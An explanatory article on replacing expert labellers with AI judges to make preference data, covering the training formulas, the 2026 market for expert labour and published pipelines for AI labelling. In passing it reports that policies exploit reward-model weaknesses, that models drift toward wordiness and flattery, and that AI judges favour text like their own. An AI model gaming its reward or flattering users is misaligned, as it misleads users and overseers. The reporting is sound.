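# Using AI models instead of experts to generate preference labels for training

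## What preference labels are, and why experts have supplied them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question is better. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train their models to produce more answers like the preferred ones. For an everyday question, almost any careful reader can supply the label. For questions in medicine, law or engineering, the companies have paid doctors, lawyers and engineers to do it, often through agencies. Researchers and developers are also experimenting with having an AI model read the two answers and supply the label.

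Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a sore knee. Answer A advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B says that ibuprofen eases pain and inflammation, recommends the dose on the packet, and adds that taking it with food protects the stomach. Both answers are polite and fluent, and B is arguably more practical, but a physician would immediately choose A. The question and its two answers, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, form a preference pair, and the physician's choice is the preference label.

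Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer is often merely the better of the two, and that a model can learn even from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Answer A, for example, does not mention that paracetamol in full daily doses can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the label does not record that omission. Labellers usually mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in early work had no midpoint, so labellers had to favour one answer. Developers often reduce the rating to a simple choice between A and B before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

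### From a label to a trained model

The mathematics starts from a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out the assumption behind it. Every answer has a score that nobody observes directly, and the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a question x with answers A and B:

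P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to question x, e is about 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can show how far apart two answers' scores are, but not how good either answer is on an absolute scale. The formula doesn't allow for ties, though later extensions do.

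To estimate the scores, developers build a reward model. They take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

In this formula, A is always the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the bleeding warning 1.2 and the ibuprofen advice 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that a labeller prefers the warning, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Training widens the difference. When it reaches 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

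If the labeller misses the drug interaction and chooses the ibuprofen advice, the same scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a loss of 1.17. The slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes on the gap between the scores, is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the mistaken one. A wrong label on a pair that the reward model already ranked correctly therefore pushes more than twice as hard as a correct label would.

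With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the model that will answer users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly one named proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal, in the form that Liu and colleagues give it, is to find the policy with the highest average value of

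r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer that the policy writes, π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labellers. A policy free to drift can end up exploiting the reward model's weaknesses instead of writing better answers. When people supply the labels, the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

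Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The best possible policy for the goal above has a known form: it gives each answer the reference model's probability, times e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair share the question, so the extra term drops out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one pair:

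loss = −log σ(β log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)))

π(A | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer A when given question x, and π₀(A | x) is the same probability for the reference model. Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that training becomes, in effect, a kind of classification, which raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the policy is now 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the bleeding warning and one twentieth as likely to write the ibuprofen advice, the logarithms of those ratios are 5 and −3. Their difference is 8, multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.37, as in the reward-model example. The ratios are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

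### Why specialist answers seemed to need specialists

Lambert, like Liu and colleagues, defends comparisons on the ground that people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In a running example from Liu and colleagues' survey, one model names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. This is an especially strong case because anyone with a search engine can label the pair.

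The warfarin pair is harder because both answers look clear and courteous to a labeller without medical training. The comparison is easy only for someone who knows about the interaction or suspects it enough to look it up. Other labellers still have to choose, and will go by visible features such as length, layout or a confident tone. Lambert counts wordiness, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

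Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. A magazine investigation, reposted under the Chinese title *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), describes growing worry in the industry that models trained on general grading had become very good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs. Nobody has an equivalent test for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies began paying professionals to describe in detail what good work in their field looks like. The investigation relies on interviews and industry opinion, and it does not separate the effect of labellers' lack of expertise from other possible causes, such as vague instructions or the training method.

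An expert may base a label on a detail that a crowd worker might miss, as the physician does with the warfarin interaction, which may take up half a sentence in a long answer. An expert can also give reasons for the choice, often as a rubric, a list of criteria that others can use to check an answer item by item. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that professional work depends on knowing how a task gets done and how a specific company does it, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. Foody has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the claim about company-specific knowledge is still plausible, since a firm's internal standards rarely appear in public text.

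Expertise does not guarantee a correct label, though. Song notes that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, and that this limits how much any model can learn from their labels. This limit follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If half the physicians choose one answer and half choose the other, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the reward model learns only that physicians are split on that pair.

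### The market for expert labour in 2026

Mercor is the best-documented seller in this market. It began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a July 2026 report based on the company's financial documents, Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

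Most of that money goes to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts their share at about two thirds of revenue and Mercor's gross margin at 33% in the second quarter. Two thirds of $614 million is roughly $410 million in six months, or a little over $2 million a day. Mercor's public claims fit that estimate. Fortune (2026) cited payouts of about $2 million a day in January, and by November Mercor was advertising more than $4 million a day. The company has kept growing since the summer. The research firm Sacra estimates that its gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, and in November Foody announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion.

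Only part of this work is choosing between two answers. Fortune describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at small tasks, such as a financial memo or a legal brief. *你可能會是下個目標* describes other jobs in the same supply chain. Some people write the rubrics, and others grade them. Some write the ideal answer to a prompt, or every step of reasoning that leads to it, and some look for requests that make a model fail. Teams of lawyers or bankers spend days role-playing a company and producing its emails, slides and forecasts, which become the setting for new tests. Rubric scores can still produce preference labels, because two answers with different scores make a preference pair. But the $614 million covers everything Mercor sells, so the amount spent on preference labels must be smaller.

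Written answers from specialists are expensive too. The Information reported that at least 300 people on one OpenAI project earned $100 an hour answering questions that took about two hours each, or roughly $200 an answer. One question required comparing methods for testing thousands of genetic variants with possible links to heart disease on a budget of less than $50,000.

Pay varies widely. Mercor gives its average contracted rate as $90 an hour, and Fortune found $86 on the company's site in January. At the upper end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. In early December 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour at Volga Partners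 to $300 at Surge AI. Actual earnings can differ from advertised rates. Workers interviewed for the magazine investigation said that projects stopped without warning, and that pay fell and deadlines tightened as projects went on. One project, in which thousands of people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, closed and then reopened with the same work at $16. That work needed no professional expertise, but it also counts towards the revenue of a company that markets experts.

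A developer usually has to pay for more than one round of labels. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so labels become less useful as the model changes and the developer has to buy more. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard much of the early data. Mathematicians and programmers have to be booked weeks ahead. As a rough calculation, an expert who is paid $90 an hour and spends ten minutes on each pair earns $15 per label. At that rate, 20,000 pairs cost $300,000 in pay, and the developer's bill is about $450,000 if the agency keeps a third of it.

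### Putting an AI judge in the expert's place

Neither loss formula contains a term for who made the label, so a developer can keep the same training procedure and have an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, choose between A and B. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Song describes a broad shift toward AI labels, from off-the-shelf models acting as labellers to models that judge their own answers, and gives cost and the variability of human judgement as the motives. Lambert says that many teams new to the field skip human preference data altogether, and that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels goes into the latest models.

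Some labels that developers buy as expert work may already come partly from chatbots. Data companies forbid their experts to use AI, because they are selling verified human judgement. But a retail specialist interviewed for the magazine investigation said she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help after managers cut the target time for a task from eight hours to three and a half.

Whether the substitution works is really three questions, and a good answer to one of them can sit beside a bad answer to another.

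To test whether AI labels match expert labels, researchers give an AI model and an expert the same pairs of answers and count how often they choose the same one. Random guessing would match the expert about 50% of the time, and experts don't always agree with one another, so the natural benchmark is the rate at which two experts agree. The overall rate can hide failures on particular kinds of pairs. For example, a model might agree with physicians whenever one answer is plainly careless, but fail on the few pairs where the better answer depends on a drug interaction.

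Training on an AI's labels can improve the model even if those labels don't agree perfectly with the experts'. If a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and errs at random, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of the better answer, so the reward model still learns the right order. Errors that all lean the same way do not cancel out. Perfect agreement also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a correct label changes little when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

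Developers often measure progress by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new model's answers are judged better than the old one's. The judge may be another AI model, so an expert might not agree that the new model improved. Suppose the AI judge that made the labels failed to account for the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen. It would have chosen answer B, and training would have moved the policy towards answers like B. If the same judge then compared the old model with the new one, it would count the change as a win, and the mistake would go unnoticed until someone who knew the drugs read the new answers.

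## How planning, ranking and revision models turn a prompt into a preference pair

Developers have several automatic ways to produce the two answers that an AI judge compares. Usually, a planning model specifies what a good answer must contain, the policy writes several candidates, a ranking model puts them in order, and a revision model rewrites the best one. A single language model can fill all of these roles if it gets a different prompt for each.

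### One question from plan to stored pair

Suppose the pipeline receives the question from the patient on warfarin who wants to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The answers and scores in this table are illustrative, but developers have published versions of every step.

| Step | What the model sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The question | A list of requirements: warn about bleeding, suggest a safer painkiller, mention that painkiller's limits |
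| Writing | The question, sometimes with the plan | Four candidate answers |
| Ranking | The question, the plan and the candidates | Scores of 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10 |
| Revision | The question, the plan, the top answer and comments on it | A new version, which adds that full daily doses of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect |
| Second ranking | The top answer and its revision, in both orders | A choice of the revision, both times |
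| Filtering | The scores and choices | A decision to keep or discard each pair |

The planning model is given only the question, because if it also had the candidates, it might just list the features of the one it already favoured. The judge and the revision model both use the plan, so a mistake in it affects more of the process than a mistake in one score. If the plan omitted the drug interaction, the judge could easily reward the ibuprofen advice, and the revision model would then polish it.

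To get several different answers from one model, developers have it pick words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. The developers of the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 generated four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). In *Thomson* (2026), each model in a pool writes one answer instead. The pool excludes models from the judge's own family, because a judge may favour text that resembles its own.

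Ranking can work by pointwise scoring or by pairwise comparison. LLM-jp-4's judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 10 for qualities such as usefulness, correctness and depth. In the Thomson pipeline, the judge compares answers two at a time, using a reference answer and criteria for the field, and the answer with the most wins ranks first. Pairwise comparison requires more judgments. Four candidates need four pointwise scores, but they form six pairs, which means twelve comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

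In the warfarin case, the top-ranked answer already warns about bleeding but lacks the caution about paracetamol. The revision model might add the caution, but it might also add padding or a wrong dose. The second ranking is meant to catch revisions that make an answer worse, and a cautious developer keeps the pair only if the ranking model prefers the revision whichever answer it sees first.

Developers then discard pairs that look unreliable. For TeleChat2, a Chinese model, the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) requires the chosen answer to score at least 8 out of 10 and to lead the rejected one by at least 2 points, since a smaller gap may be noise in the judge's scoring. The pair that scored 8 and 3 passes. A revision that lifts an answer from 8 to 9 would fail, even though a physician might consider the added caution the most useful sentence in the set. Score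 gaps are therefore a poor filter for revisions, and comparing the two versions directly works better.

Filters can also remove most of the data. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score four answers per prompt because its developers lacked the resources for human preference labels. The chosen answer had to score at least one point higher than the rejected one and also be longer. For the smaller of the two models, 60,850 prompts yielded 12,204 pairs, or about one pair for every five prompts. Because of the length requirement, a model trained on these pairs could learn to write longer answers without learning anything else about quality.

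The stored record contains only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. DPO needs nothing more, so the record omits the scores and the plan that would explain the choice.

### Best against worst, or revised against original

The warfarin question has now produced two usable pairs, one in which the best candidate is preferred to the worst and one in which the revised answer is preferred to the original. A developer can store either or both.

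Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe pairing the best answer with the worst as the conventional choice for DPO. This needs no revision model, and a wide gap in scores makes the judge less likely to have ranked the two answers in the wrong order. But the answers may differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. The worst warfarin answer, for example, recommends the dangerous drug, but it may also be shorter and less tidy than the best one.

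A revised answer usually keeps most of the original's wording, so the preference mostly reflects what the revision changed. In the example, that is one sentence about paracetamol. A chain of revisions can also supply several pairs for one question. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used feedback from people, obtained 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers by pairing each version with the next.

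Some developers skip the judge and label each answer according to how it was produced. *RACE-Align* (2025) pairs an answer written using web searches with one written directly, and always labels the first as chosen. *G-Zero* (2026) favours the answer that the model wrote with a hint, which works somewhat like a plan. Training then teaches the model to answer as if it had received the hint. This removes the ranking step, but the label is wrong whenever the method assumed to be better produces the worse answer. If a web search turned up a page that wrongly recommended ibuprofen to people on warfarin, the answer based on that page would still go into the data as the better one.

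### Constitutional AI and the first large set of AI labels

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic combined critique, revision and AI choice to train a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. Instead of labels, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Under one of them, the model chooses the less harmful of two answers, favouring the one that sounds more like a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person.

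The first stage used revision. Bai and colleagues gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model might recommend an app. They then told the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it accordingly. Each round of criticism and revision used a principle drawn at random, and each prompt went through four rounds. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had generated 140,335, so the process produced more than 700,000 revisions. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate these revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. Later developers would pair the revisions with the original answers, but Bai and colleagues did not.

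Preference labels came in the second stage. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model saw the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The researchers recorded the probability that it gave to each letter and used those probabilities as a soft label. If p is the probability of A, and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

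loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

With p = 0.7, this loss is smallest when Δ is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An uncertain label therefore trains the reward model to give the two responses slightly different scores, while a label of exactly 1 would keep pushing the scores apart. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so even the most confident label corresponded to a gap of only 0.41.

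This stage produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from crowdworkers and trained one reward model on both, so about 57% of the labels came from a model.

Crowdworkers also tested the results in more than 18,000 comparisons between models. They found the chatbot trained on AI harm labels more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They told the testers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, but the people who supplied the older harm labels had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the new chatbot's lead may therefore come from the change in instructions. With too much training, the chatbot also became harsh or fell back on stock phrases, telling users that they were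 "valid, valued, and cared for".

*Constitutional AI* dealt with harm that crowdworkers could recognise. A principle can direct a judge model to choose the safer answer about warfarin, but the model must still be able to identify that answer. Others have since repeated the method on a smaller scale. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes a version that used Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, and replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning with DPO. Of about 6,000 pairs, the experiment left out the 3% on which the judge gave no preference.

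### Planning what to check

Sixteen general principles can't cover what a good answer to a particular medical or legal question must contain. Developers could write a checklist for each field, but that would bring the experts back. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge at Meta to write a new plan for every question. They named it EvalPlanner. For a question x and answers a and b, it writes a plan z, carries out the plan in a passage of reasoning e, and gives a verdict y. The probability of a verdict is

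P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) · P(e | z, x, a, b) · P(y | e, z, x, a, b)

The sums run over every plan and every passage of reasoning the model might write. The plan depends only on x, so the model cannot tailor the criteria to an answer it prefers. The later steps also depend on the two answers.

One published example describes a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for the place's name and type. EvalPlanner's plan requires exactly those two items, and the judge chooses answer B because answer A also gives the location and price. But the plan also contains a reference answer, "French pub", and the judge marks both answers down for writing just "pub", even though "pub" is arguably correct. This mistake didn't change the verdict because it affected both answers equally. In a plan for a medical question, a similar mistake might count against only the better answer.

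To train the judge, Saha and colleagues needed pairs in which they already knew the better answer. For general requests, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, then treated that answer as the worse reply to the original. For mathematics problems, they paired solutions that reached the right result with solutions that didn't. This gave them about 22,000 pairs without human labels. For each question, the judge being trained wrote five plans and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. Judgements that reached the known verdict became chosen examples for training the judge with DPO, and the others became rejected examples.

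EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, while the Llama 3.1 model it started from scored 84.0%. That was a record in January 2025 for judges that write out their reasoning. The gains were much less consistent on JudgeBench, which contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. JudgeBench counted a verdict only if it was right with the answers shown in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. The version built on Llama 3.1 rose only from 50.3% to 50.9%, and on the knowledge questions it fell from 53.9% to 48.1%. A version built on Llama 3.3 rose from 48.6% to 56.6%. A plan can include a check for drug interactions, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. Saha and colleagues left the use of EvalPlanner to train a policy for future work, so their results concern its verdicts and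 not the quality of a finished chatbot.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) starts with written criteria instead and has a model, DeepSeek-V3.2, construct situations in which each criterion matters. About 2,000 provisions of Chinese law yielded 6,000 preference pairs. In medicine, 22,000 criteria yielded only 2,000 pairs, because the criteria often involved several steps of reasoning and applied only in very specific circumstances. The caution about paracetamol, for example, is irrelevant to most people with a sore knee but important to someone on warfarin, so a useful pair has to involve a patient who takes warfarin.

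### Revising until the judge stops

A revision model can improve an answer, but it has no natural stopping point. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, uses a judge to decide when to stop. One model, given three different prompts, writes feedback on the current answer, rewrites the answer using that feedback, and compares the two versions. To compare them, it scores each for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance and adds up the scores. If the new version wins, it becomes the current answer and the cycle repeats. The process ends when the old version wins or after ten rounds.

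Cayir and colleagues ran this process on about 78,000 questions and answers from Tulu, a public training set. Most questions needed only one or two revisions. Each question produced a chain of answers in which the judge preferred every version to the one before it. Without the judge, the revision model tended to add words without improving the answer. After many rounds, GPT-4 preferred the answers revised with the judge in up to 72.5% of comparisons.

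Cayir and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by showing it each pair of neighbouring versions ten times, in random positions. It always preferred the first revision to the original answer, but its consistency fell to 80% within the first four revisions. It was close to 50% for the final comparison, between the last accepted answer and the revision the judge had rejected, so the decision to stop was nearly random. Pairs from the start of a chain are therefore much more dependable than the last pair. Even a consistent judge can be wrong, though, for example if it lacks information about a drug interaction.

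To test whether the revised data were useful, the researchers trained two Llama models on the final answers and compared them with the same models trained on the original Tulu answers. *Refine-n-Judge* says in its introduction that, with GPT-4 as the judge, the new models won 70% of comparisons at the smaller size and 75% at the larger. Its detailed results list 61.6% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same test. Judges from other companies gave figures similar to the lower pair: Claude preferred the new models 62.1% and 70.9% of the time, and Gemini 64.2% and 69.2%. The lower figures are safer to use, and they still show a clear preference for the new models, at least among AI judges.

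However, Cayir and colleagues trained these models to imitate the last answer in each chain and did not use the rejected versions. The win rates are evidence that the revised answers were better examples to copy. The pipeline's stated purpose is to produce preference data, but these results do not establish whether the chains would work as preference pairs.

A model that writes, revises and judges an answer can miss the same problem each time. *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to comment on the first one's answer. The most successful combination used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the writer and Google's Gemma-2-9B as the reviewer. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the revised answers to Llama's alone 71.8% of the time and to Gemma's alone 73.8% of the time. Against GPT-4o's own answers, the revised answers won 49.0% of the time. When Llama reviewed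 its own work, its revised answers beat its unrevised ones in 65.8% of comparisons, so most of the gain came from having a review and a smaller part from using a second model.

### Juries, debates and judges with tools

Arif and colleagues also compared ways of organising the judge. A single judge scores the answers. A jury takes the votes of several models. In a debate, a model argues about the scores in the roles of a psychologist, a critic and a member of the general public, and each role then votes. The researchers measured how well each method matched human choices with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

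| Method | FairEval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as single judge | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best jury on each test | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o in debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

The row for juries overstates how well any one jury did, because a different jury won on each test. The jury that came top on FairEval, which has only 80 questions, scored 0.604 on PandaLM-Eval, well below GPT-4o alone. Arif and colleagues chose the single judge, which was steadier and cheaper. The tests use general questions, so the table is weak evidence of how any of these methods would do with specialist answers.

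To build their preference data, Arif and colleagues had the writer and reviewer produce three versions of each answer. GPT-4o picked the best version as the chosen answer, and the other two became the rejected answers. An early version can therefore be chosen if later revisions made the answer worse. They published the pairs but didn't train a model on them.

Adding more judges doesn't help if they all lack the relevant information. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge tools instead. For text, the policy, Llama-2-7B-chat, wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o ranked them using web search and scores from an existing reward model, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. GPT-4o then graded the pair in response to a separate prompt. If the grade was too low, the system rewrote the instructions for both the policy and the judge and tried again. This check is weaker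 than an independent one because GPT-4o was grading the result of its own ranking.

The finished dataset has 58,000 pairs and covers text, photographs, medical images and robot control. Zhou and colleagues trained the policies with DPO in several rounds and report average improvements of 18.55% on text and 30.05% on medical images. Some of the text tests, such as school mathematics problems, have fixed correct answers, so these gains don't depend entirely on another AI judge's opinion. Tools also seem to have made the judge more accurate. On 200 selected photograph examples, human evaluators found its rankings right 89.6% of the time with tools and the feedback loop, and 67.2% without them.

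*Anyprefer* covers only one specialist field, medicine, and its 30% improvement there can't be credited to AI preference labels because the procedure was different. Zhou and colleagues found that current medical image models couldn't write answers good enough to serve as the chosen side, so they used reference answers from existing datasets, including a collection of radiology examinations. The policy wrote only the rejected side, and the AI judge never decided which answer was better.

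### How far the builders' results go

Published work describes the planning, ranking and revision roles in separate systems. *The Fellowship of the LLMs* comes closest to combining them, since the reviewer's suggestions act as a small plan for each rewrite, but it has no separate planning model and no trained policy. EvalPlanner plans and compares but doesn't revise. Refine-n-Judge writes feedback, revises and compares, using the same criteria for every question. None of this work gives a tie rate or a measure of final model quality for the full sequence in the warfarin example.

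Two related projects combine more of the steps but either keep experts in the process or stop before training a policy. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts compare three answers side by side, in under five minutes per question, and their comments become a revision plan for a language model. This puts the human effort into the planning step, where a missing fact would do the most harm. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a system that finds and rewrites weak passages in prose, then uses a reward model to select the best edit. Experts ranked the selected edits highest on average in all six combinations of three kinds of writing and two language models. Their preference was clearest for fiction, which made up most of the reward model's training data. The system used its rankings to pick a better final text rather than to train a policy.

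Apart from the projects with experts, most of this evidence comes from demonstrations by the people who built the pipelines. A demonstration can show that the process runs without human help, what it produces and whether scores rise afterwards. For example, *Anyprefer* used models to produce 58,000 usable preference pairs.

But the trained policy is usually compared with the untrained model or with a model trained on older data. It can beat both and still be worse than a policy trained on the same number of expert labels. The scores often come from GPT-4 or a similar judge, which may have blind spots, and crowdworkers, not experts, tested Anthropic's chatbot. Any of these scores can rise even if a physician would reject many of the labels.

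A few builders have had an expert check the AI's labels. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a health-coaching chatbot trained entirely on an AI judge's scores. A practitioner trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, reviewed 80 preference pairs blind and agreed with the judge on 62, or 77.5%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The researchers had also picked the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the judge's preference was clearest, so agreement across the whole training set was probably lower.

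## Experiments that vary one step of the pipeline

Builders usually change several parts of a pipeline at once, so when the policy improves, they can't tell which change helped. In an ablation, researchers vary one choice, hold everything else fixed, train a policy on each version of the data and compare the results. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for three choices: how to score answers, which prompts to keep and how to pair the answers.

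They started from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that many open pipelines have copied. A mixed pool of models wrote four answers to each of its 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The usual pairing rule is to take the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and pick the rejected one at random from the other three.

He and colleagues replaced the old pool of models with 17 newer open ones. They also replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3.1-70B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Each prompt got eight answers, four from the policy and four from other models. The policy was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that already follows instructions but has had no preference training. Most experiments used 30,000 pairs, and all used DPO with the same settings. Before DPO, the policy averaged 34.03 out of 100 on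 five benchmarks.

### How the judge scores answers

With the shortest instruction, the judge saw one answer and gave it a number. Training on those labels raised the policy's average to 43.45. The average was 41.47 when the judge saw two answers together and scored both, 41.75 when it was asked to explain its view first, and 41.30 when the instruction described what each range of scores meant. The most elaborate instruction, which combined explanations with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, produced the lowest average, 40.33.

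This result is only limited evidence against planning models, because the checklists were weak. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote them from the prompt alone. In a published example about a marketing method, the checklist covers whether the summary is clear, concise and accurate, but doesn't specify what an accurate summary would contain. A checklist that names the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen would give the judge far more information. The experiment also tested checklists only when the judge saw two answers, so it doesn't show whether they would help a judge that scores one answer at a time.

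Scoring answers one at a time also came first when He and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and when they repeated it with prompts from UltraFeedback. But on the UltraFeedback prompts, its lead over the best two-answer instruction shrank to 0.73 points. The ranking of the two-answer instructions changed from one repeat to the next, so the small differences among them are probably noise. A single score also worked better than an average of five sampled scores (by 1.9 points) or a score computed from the judge's token probabilities (by 1.4 points).

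The choice between the two large judges hardly mattered: the policy averaged 43.45 with Llama's labels and 43.42 with Qwen's. A judge's RewardBench score also did not predict how well the policy would perform. A specialised 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.0, but Llama's labels produced a policy that was 1.4 points better.

### Which prompts to keep

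To choose prompts, He and colleagues had the judge score five answers to each prompt and calculated the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less made the best training data. They also gave results that were 2.2 points better on average than prompts that two language models had rated as clear and specific. He and colleagues suggest that when the scores are close, the policy has to learn fine distinctions instead of just avoiding obvious mistakes.

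Part of this has a simpler explanation. If two of a prompt's five scores differ by 4, the variance of the five is at least 1.6, even when the other three lie exactly midway between them. The low-variance group therefore excludes every prompt with a gap that large, and He and colleagues found separately that pairs with large gaps train the policy badly.

Repeated ranking keeps a prompt only if the judge ranks its answers similarly each time. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) collected answers from seven models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set of seven five times, shuffling the answers each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five rankings. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent about the worst answer, ranking 20.2% of the bottom answers last every time.

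To measure consistency, Devine used Kendall's W. For m rankings of n answers, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each answer's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between those totals and their average. With five rankings of seven answers, W is S/700. W equals 1 if all five rankings are identical and 0 if every answer has the same total.

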